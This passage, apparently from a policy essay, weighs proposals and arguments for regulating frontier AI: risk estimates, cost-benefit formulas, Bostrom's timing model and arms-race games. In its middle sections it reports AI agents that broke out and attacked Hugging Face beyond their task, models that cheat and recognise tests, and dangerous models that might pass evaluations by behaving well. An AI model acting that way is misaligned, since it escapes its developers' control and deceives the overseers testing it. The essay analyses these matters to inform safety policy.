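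This would pass more of the six tests than any of the documents in the table, because it gives someone outside the company the power to say no, though how much power depends on the details. Calvin says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress earlier set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports and tests would have "teeth", because a company could write a report that met the requirements but revealed little. Punto Informatico thinks a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but President Trump could veto it.

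Others want to go further. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wants a complete ban on recursive self-improvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He thinks Anthropic should lobby governments for it and coordinate with other companies.

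Researchers at MIRI drafted an international treaty in 2025 that would set the limit even earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the countries do not trust each other, members would track AI chips and check how owners use them. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist yet.

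Christiano's position falls between these. He advises companies to stop improving their algorithms now, because a pause that starts only after an alarming result could come too late.

| Proposal | What triggers the restriction | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | A powerful new model, or a failure to meet a safety threshold | Government, with outside testers and evaluators | For each model, after 60 to 90 days and once the company meets the threshold |
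| Christiano's early slowdown | Nothing further: it starts now | The companies, at first | When companies can protect their models and research secrets |
| Coxon's ban | AI systems developing their own successors | Governments and companies together | No end point: he wants a complete ban |
| Casar and Sanders' bill | AI too powerful for people to control | US government | Never |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above a limit on computing power, or banned research | Member states, by tracking chips and inspecting their use | When development can continue without catastrophic risk |

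The triggers for the bans on superintelligence and on self-improvement are the hardest to measure. Nobody can test whether an AI is too powerful to control without building it. AI already does part of the work of developing its successors, so a ban on self-improvement would have to specify how much is allowed. A cap on computing power is much easier to measure, and inspectors can check it before the model exists. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms could let a developer get the same ability from a tenth as much. The treaty's members would then have to lower the cap or restrict the algorithms, and research is harder to inspect than data centers.

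### From Monday to Friday

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model one weekend, and tests on Monday show that the model could replace all of the company's research staff at twice their cost. A rival is perhaps two months behind.

Under Anthropic's current rules, the staff who ran the tests would presumably tell the Responsible Scaling Officer on Monday. The 14-day wait already keeps the model from working on its successors, though not from safety research. By Wednesday, the officer and the chief executive might agree that the model has crossed the threshold. They would then have to decide whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic probably doesn't have that evidence, because a rival is only two months behind.

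On Friday, then, the waiting period for the model still has more than a week to run. METR's researchers may know about the model and may be worried. After the wait, Anthropic's policy would let it use the model to work on the next one if the chief executive and the officer found the risk acceptable. They would also need approval from the board and the trust if their case relied heavily on the rival being just as dangerous. Once Anthropic was using the model internally and judged its risks significantly greater than those in its published analyses, it would have 30 days to publish a new analysis. The next full risk report, the kind that can require outside review, might be months away.

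Under Amodei's proposed law, Anthropic would have done much of the work before Monday by assessing the risks before training. On Monday, evaluators inside the company would see the results along with the staff. By Wednesday, independent testers could be examining the model. On Friday, Anthropic would still have to wait two or three months before using the model to help build its successor, and the rival would face the same wait when its own model was ready. If the testers found the model unsafe, the government could block it.

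The two cases differ most in how they treat a competitor. Anthropic's policy removes the duty to delay when a competitor is close behind, while the law makes the competitor wait too, so Anthropic loses much less by being careful. But before anyone could use the outline, Congress would still have to say which official can block a model, how quickly the official must decide, and whether the company may use the model in the meantime.

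Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors should have stopped the training before the model reached Monday's tests. If they had missed it, the members would need to find out who trained the model and where the copies were, and a cap on computing power wouldn't help with that.

### Whether anyone has a plan for superintelligence

Some critics think all of this avoids the main problem. They say companies have rules for the next model or two, but no account of how people would stay safe alongside systems far more capable than themselves. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (thezvi), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI hopes to keep people in the loop, but he expects competition to push them out once they no longer contribute anything, and asks, "What's the plan?"

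People who have worked at the companies make related complaints. Coxon says that "the companies are the problem" and warns that Anthropic may be able to achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, compared AI developing itself to a mad scientist's project in a comic book. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of that process. It was therefore still working on the rule in the same month that it treated the threshold as reached.

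The companies could reply that engineers made aircraft safe one fault at a time, without a master plan. Amodei similarly argues that the risk depends on the choices people make along the way, and that good choices can make it very small. Anthropic states in its policy that nobody can yet specify which tests or protections future models will need. Amodei also thinks that good practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about safety. When new employees turn down other firms and tell them they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those firms tend to become interested in it.

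This reply is right that a complete plan is too much to ask for. Someone who had tried to write one in 2016 would have got most of the details wrong. Working step by step has also produced improvements, such as lower rates of cheating in some companies' models. But it works only if people notice each fault and survive it, and critics expect both conditions to stop holding. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that safe AI is impossible, but doesn't explain how he would find out.

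A developer can work one step at a time and still decide beforehand what would make it refuse the next step. For instance, it could commit to not letting a model work on its successor until outside researchers had hidden a fault in a similar model and confirmed that the developer's checks found it. The developer could make such a rule without knowing what superintelligence will be like, but it would need to give someone else the power to enforce it.

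## Whether the risk is too speculative to act on

A rule that can stop a developer has downsides from the day it takes effect, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has never happened. Critics who call that catastrophe speculative can mean three things. Some think nobody can know how likely it is, some think it is unlikely, and others think the scenario rests on a misunderstanding of the technology. These positions need different answers, and the first two contradict each other, because someone who trusts no estimate of the risk can't also call it negligible.

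### When nobody can know the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar events in the past. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. But AI has never wiped out a species, and we can't infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

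Another way to estimate a risk is to use a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how often a large one should occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large it must be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for estimating how likely AI research is to lead to loss of control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust because of a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record doesn't help here. Suppose an accurate forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a nervous one does the same but never goes below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the nervous forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another. Very unlikely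 events make up a small part of anyone's record, and exaggerating their probability barely lowers a forecaster's score, so someone can have an excellent record and still greatly overestimate remote dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and an estimate that nobody can explain doesn't do that.

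Critics who call the risk too speculative are right that the estimates are unreliable. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, giving different groups different versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question covered any way AI might cause this, but 10% in a group asked only about people's inability to control AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome.

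But the uncertainty applies in both directions, as a reader of the essay replied. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. Their argument about justification also applies to developers. A company that runs a system that might kill bystanders is acting on the controversial belief that the system is safe, and the bystanders can reasonably reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but governments don't apply it to aircraft or medicines, whose makers have to show that their products are safe.

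*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable. If an expert calls the risk "serious", nobody can check later how wrong they were. Checking probabilities works much better for forecasts of AI progress than for those of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of progress. A government can therefore avoid much of the problem by tying its rules to measurable results, such as whether a model can break into a test network, without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

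### Whether governments need extraordinary powers

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, restricts companies whose products others might misuse, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these things an intervention does, the stronger its justification has to be.

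They worry most about attempts to stop the spread of dangerous AI the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival countries can match the best models within months. A government that kept trying would need to restrict open models, license releases and perhaps control where researchers may travel.

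Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A government could pay for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals, schools and power grids, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help against any attacker, with or without AI. Software security is a good precedent. Automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and although anyone can download them, defenders have made them a core part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

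Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to build resilience is a good response to misuse, but a much weaker one to a system that escapes its developer's control. Better security makes a hospital harder for such a system to attack, but it does not help the developer notice or stop the system. Resilience also takes years to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start now, so they accept much of the argument about timing in the case of misuse.

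Their definition even gives a reason to pass some laws early, since a government that refuses to prepare is more likely to end up using emergency powers. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was arguably extraordinary in all three ways. If Congress had already decided who could issue such an order, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, a similar order would at least have gone through the normal process.

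### What people estimate

The case that the risk is low rests largely on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about the risk of extinction and mostly failed. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, and their 75th percentile was 1%.

Recent figures from people who work on AI safety are much higher. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report citing Business Insider, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has said that 10% is not an unreasonable estimate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but sees no credible way for humanity to disappear in the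 near future.

Paul Christiano gave several figures in the autumn of 2026. His September estimates, shown in the table, come from a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

| Estimate | Event | Period | Whose estimate, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
| 3% (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 |
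| 5% (median) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Over 10% | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Hubinger, September 2026 |
| 4% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | Christiano, 9 September 2026 |
| 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 3 years | Christiano, 9 September 2026 |
| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | 1 year | Christiano, podcast of 16 November 2026 |
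| "Maybe 20 percent" | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | Christiano, November 2026 |
| "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way | Not stated in that sentence | Christiano, lecture of 9 November 2026 |

These numbers describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake. People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat the numbers. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opens by suggesting that 50-50 may be the best odds available. Christiano gave those odds for the most reckless path, and said he hoped the real probability was much lower. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) does keep a condition, that AI companies take no proactive steps.

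Christiano's one-year figure seems to have risen from 4% to 10% in about ten weeks. But in multiples, anything above about 3% is "more like" 10% than 1%, so his view may have changed less than the headlines suggest. Even a real rise from 4% to 10% wouldn't be absurd, since it requires evidence only about 2.7 times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that isn't. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he also cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours. AI completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier, and now completes about 40%. This is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but weaker evidence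 that people would lose control of it.

Christiano said in his lectures that there is no quantitative model or comparable past event to consult, and that any estimate of the risk is a subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor say almost exactly the same thing, but they conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates, while Christiano concludes that people should act anyway.

The low estimates also have problems. The superforecasters made theirs before the release of GPT-4, and their skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far can't establish that the risk is low either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably be very low, but it would describe today's technology rather than the systems people worry about.

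Someone can also be fairly sure that the risk is low and still have reason to worry. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 30%. The average is 6.4%, although the true risk is probably 0.5%. People who had to make one irreversible decision today should use the average, but if they can first find out which risk is the true one, that information is very valuable.

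### Whether the scenario misunderstands AI

In July 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made this objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He was answering Andrea Miotti, head of the nonprofit ControlAI, who had argued there for an international ban on superintelligence. Kaplan thinks such fears depend on three mistakes.

The danger from AI doesn't depend on whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. One critic argues that it can't, because intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty. He may be right, but a system that is excellent at hacking and persuasion could do great harm even if it is bad at music, and people can test those skills separately.

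Kaplan also thinks it is a mistake to expect runaway self-improvement. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can't cut it below zero. Every process has such a limit, but the limit for AI could still be far above human ability.

His most important claim is that computers have no goals apart from their instructions. He wrote this the day after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he took the attack as support for the claim. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the system to pursue advanced hacking. The system broke out, finished its task and reported its results.

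This is partly right. Even the introduction to Christiano's lectures says that the agents lacked the ambition to take over and didn't see people as obstacles. But they attacked a company without being told to, because doing so helped with their assigned task. Kaplan calls a system's failure to carry out its user's intentions a "bug", while safety researchers call it misalignment. The name makes little difference if nobody can stop the system. A system also doesn't need a will of its own to resist a shutdown, as the off-switch game illustrates.

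Kaplan wants regulation in which independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. If these experts are to approve a system before people use it, somebody has to hire and train them first, so even his position supports some of the early work.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful version of the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improving AI would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims of such rapid growth need extraordinary evidence, and that their defenders haven't provided it.

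He gives five reasons for doubt, including that good ideas tend to become harder to find. He also warns against extending a trend just because it has been fast. A famous 1960 model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted past growth well, but growth then slowed.

Christiano replies that existing evidence, though very uncertain, suggests the self-improvement loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. He thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, AI companies could make more progress in algorithms than in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. After Thorstad's paper came out, METR published a finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which gives Christiano's view some support. Thorstad could fairly answer that population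 growth also sped up before it slowed.

But people need much less evidence to take precautions than to believe the hypothesis. Someone who starts by giving it a 1% chance would need evidence 99 times as likely if it is true as if it is false to raise their estimate to 50%. To raise it to 10%, they would need evidence only 11 times as likely. The argument about timing also rests on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. A failure could be unrecoverable even if the system exceeded people by much less than people exceed mice, especially if careless people had given it access to important computers.

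### Precautions have risks too

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting without proof. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

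The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits everything, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Requiring long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients may die waiting for a good one. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

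The history of encryption shows how restricting a technology out of fear can go wrong. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the US government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of the software and proposed guaranteed government access to private messages. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Kaplan makes a similar point about AI, which could help people design vaccines or prevent many of the more than one million annual road deaths.

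Delay can also cause permanent losses, because people may die waiting for a vaccine even if it eventually arrives. An argument for accepting delay because control over AI may be lost permanently must therefore compare the sizes of the losses as well as whether people can reverse them.

Sunstein supports a narrower precautionary principle for potential catastrophes, provided that people also consider what the precautions cost and what risks they create. His objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures. But the Rio version doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a measure is worth its cost.

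### How likely the catastrophe would have to be

Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and s the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure breaks even when the probability of catastrophe without it is:

p = C / (s × L)

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost ten years' output, or $1,000 trillion, and that either preparation or a slowdown would reduce its probability by a tenth. Preparation costing $0.1 trillion would break even if the probability of catastrophe were 0.1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.1%. A slowdown costing $20 trillion would break even at a probability of 20 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 20%.

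On these figures, someone who puts the risk at the superforecasters' 0.38% should pay for the preparation and reject the slowdown, and so should someone who puts it at 10%. But all the inputs except world output are invented, and changing one can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Preparation costing $0.1 trillion | Slowdown costing $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10 years' output, 10% of the risk removed | 0.1% | 20% |
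| Same loss, 1% of the risk removed | 1% | Never worth it |
| Same loss, 50% of the risk removed | 0.02% | 4% |
| Loss of 1 year's output, 10% of the risk removed | 1% | Never worth it |
| Loss of 100 years' output, 10% of the risk removed | 0.01% | 2% |

"Never worth it" means that the formula gives 200%, which is higher than any probability can be. In every row, the probability needed to justify preparation is 1% or lower, so people who disagree about almost everything else could still agree to prepare. Whether a slowdown is worth it depends heavily on how much of the risk it would remove. Christiano and his critics could agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about slowing down, if he thought a slowdown would remove half of it and they thought it would remove a tenth.

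That share may be even harder to estimate than the probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is easy to imagine an asteroid approaching while nobody acts. With AI, developers already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is unclear what "the risk without the measure" means. The share can also be negative, because the risk may go up if careful companies slow down and careless ones take the lead. In that case, no probability, however high, would justify the slowdown.

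The formula also leaves out other things. It measures deaths only as lost output, which many people will find wrong, and it assumes the cost already includes the benefits people lose by waiting.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L is large enough, the formula justifies almost anything. Suppose someone counts everyone who might ever live and values their loss at a billion years of today's output. The $20 trillion slowdown then breaks even at a probability of two in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is enough reason to believe in God.

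The same reasoning supports the opposite policy just as easily. There might be a one-in-a-billion chance that slowing AI would leave people without some invention they need to survive an asteroid or a plague. Nobody can tell which of these tiny probabilities is larger, so the calculation gives no guidance.

A tiny probability of a vast loss should not decide policy when its only support is that nobody can rule it out, when an equally good story points the other way, or when nobody has a reason to think the proposed measure would help. The risk of losing control of AI has stronger support. Researchers have seen models cheat, recognise when they are being tested and attack outside systems without permission, and AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. This evidence doesn't establish a probability, but it does make the danger more than a bare possibility. Cheap preparation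 would be justified even if the potential loss were ten years of output rather than a billion.

### What to do under deep uncertainty

Measures remain justified if they cost little compared with the possible loss, do some good even if the risk turns out to be small, and are easy to reverse. Incident reporting, government staff who can test AI models, and better security for hospitals and power grids all qualify. So does legal authority to stop a dangerous system, if courts can review how officials use it. Security for model weights costs developers more, but it also protects them from ordinary theft. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building up governments' ability to respond to many scenarios, makes a similar case. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that the capabilities of such systems are very uncertain, and that some government oversight is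 unavoidable for a technology so important to national security.

A long general slowdown, a permanent ban on superintelligence and broad restrictions on open models need stronger evidence. Their supporters have to show, with more than speculation about the far future, that the risk is substantial, that the measure would remove much of it, and that less careful developers wouldn't take the lead.

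A government can also decide now that it will slow AI development only if certain evidence appears. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and a slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 20%. Suppose also that a test would give a warning in 80% of the cases that are heading for catastrophe and in 10% of the others. A warning would raise the estimated risk to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, which is enough to justify a slowdown. The warning must come early enough for the slowdown to remove as large a share of the risk as it would if it began now.

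Whether an alarm justifies the slowdown also depends on how good the test is. If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, it might raise the alarm in only 20% of the cases heading for catastrophe. The risk after an alarm would then be about 9.5%, still too low to justify the slowdown. A government in that position should spend its money on better tests first.

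## What acting early could cost

Better tests have few drawbacks, but other ways of acting early could have serious ones, even if the danger is real. Acting early can mean preparing, which is getting security, monitoring, legal authority and tested procedures ready, or slowing, which is building more capable AI later than developers otherwise would. Most objections to acting early are objections to slowing.

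### People who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, even a short delay might lead to millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone a healthy 20-year-old's annual risk of death, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

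Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. His equations imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. If the risk is above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column comes from the formula.

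| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
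| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Most of the waits are short, but some end in a launch so risky that few governments would defend it. In the 10% row, people launch with a nearly one in five chance of killing everyone.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among roughly 8.2 billion people is about 0.76% a year. With that figure, the formula gives a wait until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years.

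The results also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, so he gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thought its implications worth working out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. But in a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once people have the actual system to study, so Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

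That pause would be dangerous without preparation. Researchers can study a finished system for a year only if it can't escape, nobody can steal it, and someone has the authority to keep it switched off if it fails its tests. Preparation can also bring the benefits sooner. If the starting risk is 50%, removing 50% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10% cuts the wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and the risk at launch from 19% to 3.4%.

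Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using the current ones. Medical researchers have barely begun to use these, so some of the cures people hope for from AI would still come.

### Rules written too soon

Early rules may require the wrong things. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies spend their time on paperwork that doesn't reduce the real danger. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to pause later, because they would remember the first one as pointless.

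The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the value of waiting for information in a 1974 paper about developing wild land. A country that leaves an old forest standing can still clear it next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but once it clears the forest, it can't get it back for centuries. Clearing the forest now therefore has a hidden drawback, the loss of that choice. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

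Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of failing. Waiting a year reduces that value from 10 to 9. The table shows the average result of launching now and of waiting.

| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs 100, and tests during the year reveal whether the system will fail | 4.5 | 8.55 |
| Failure costs 100, and the tests reveal nothing | 4.5 | 3.55 |
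| Failure costs 10 because people can undo it, and the tests reveal whether the system will fail | 9 | 8.55 |

Launching now looks worthwhile in the top row, but waiting is nearly twice as good. Waiting is a mistake in the other two rows, because people either learn nothing from it or could have learned with less loss by trying the system and correcting it. Option value therefore favours delay only when failure is permanent and people use the time to learn more.

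The same reasoning counts against restrictions that nobody can remove. Laws are usually easier to reverse than extinction, but Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares officials who repeatedly postpone a launch to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible. Restrictions should therefore expire unless legislators renew them, and they should include tests for when to lift them.

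Many early rules don't require much foresight. In his interview with Shapira, Stephen Casper discusses three failures from 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT flattered users to the point of sometimes encouraging suicide, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok also let users create nude images of real people. Casper says researchers understood the causes well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent all three. He expects 10 or 100 disasters from carelessness or malice for each one that nobody could have foreseen. If he is right, a law requiring companies to follow known good practice would prevent a lot of harm, though it might not prevent the unfamiliar failures that mostly concern the argument about timing.

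Governments can also agree on definitions before they agree on limits. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a diplomacy organisation, cites the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no binding limits but gave countries common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Seven weeks later, scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed within about two years. If the hole had never appeared, countries would have lost little by adopting the Convention.

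### Who gains power from regulation

Safety rules can give an advantage to the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 20%. The large company may even welcome the rule. Regulators can avoid much of this by applying strict rules only to the most capable models, since few start-ups can afford to train those. But they have to raise the threshold as the technology improves. Otherwise, ordinary companies will need a licence for models that are no longer dangerous.

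Governments can abuse these powers too. An official who can shut down dangerous models could use that power against a model because its owner supports the opposition. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more risk of a coup.

He also describes a trade-off, in which an agreement that restrains everyone more reliably requires a more powerful enforcer. A leading company's voluntary slowdown needs no enforcement, and it can't last for ever because it ends as soon as a rival catches up. A global ban with strict inspection could hold much longer, but nobody could continue the work elsewhere if the ban turned out to be a mistake, and the body enforcing it might become oppressive. Without strict inspection, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

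Leaving AI unregulated can also concentrate power in a few companies. Casper supports a pause partly for this reason. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, and thinks most of the best ways to reduce it involve checks on power.

How much a safety law concentrates power depends heavily on its details. Publishing incident reports and letting independent researchers test models spread information, which makes it harder for companies or officials to abuse their position. Emergency authority to stop a system concentrates power, but legislators can limit it by requiring a court to review each order within days, making the official publish the reasons, and letting the order lapse unless a court renews it. These limits slow the government down a little, and they could fail if the courts are weak, so concentration of power is a serious objection even for people who only want to prepare.

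### The careful side may lose

A company that pauses for a month today lets its rivals gain about a month. Rodriguez argues that once a rival's AI does all of the research, the same pause could let that rival gain several months. Companies already allow for competition in their safety rules. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

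Countries face the same problem. In the table below, each country can hold back or race, and the numbers show how good the outcome is for country A and then for country B. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Each country ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
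| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Verification can change the outcome. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. A country that cheats then gets 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on average, and the other country gets 0.8.

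| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| A races | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Now neither country gains by cheating if it expects the other to hold back. Even a one-third chance of catching a cheat would be enough to remove the gain. But A should still race if it is sure that B will, so verification makes an agreement stable, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will sign it. In this example, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that B will do the same, whereas without verification it should race even if it is sure that B will hold back.

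*AI race needs a brake pedal* proposes using a slowdown to build a system for verifying that nobody is developing AI in secret. But countries that distrust each other would each want that system in place before slowing down. They could develop inspection methods now, while still racing.

The values in the table also depend on what governments believe. If a government thinks a race is almost harmless, it might value both racing at 3 and both holding back at 2, so inspectors wouldn't persuade it to stop. If it thinks the winner will lose control of the result, it might value racing alone at 0, and it would have no reason to race against a country that was holding back. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects views to move toward this second belief if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see the danger in existing systems. He thinks the United States and China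 could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, though an immediate deal on AI that improves itself may be harder.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country shouldn't give up lasting safety for a lead that disappears quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did for makers of electric cars.

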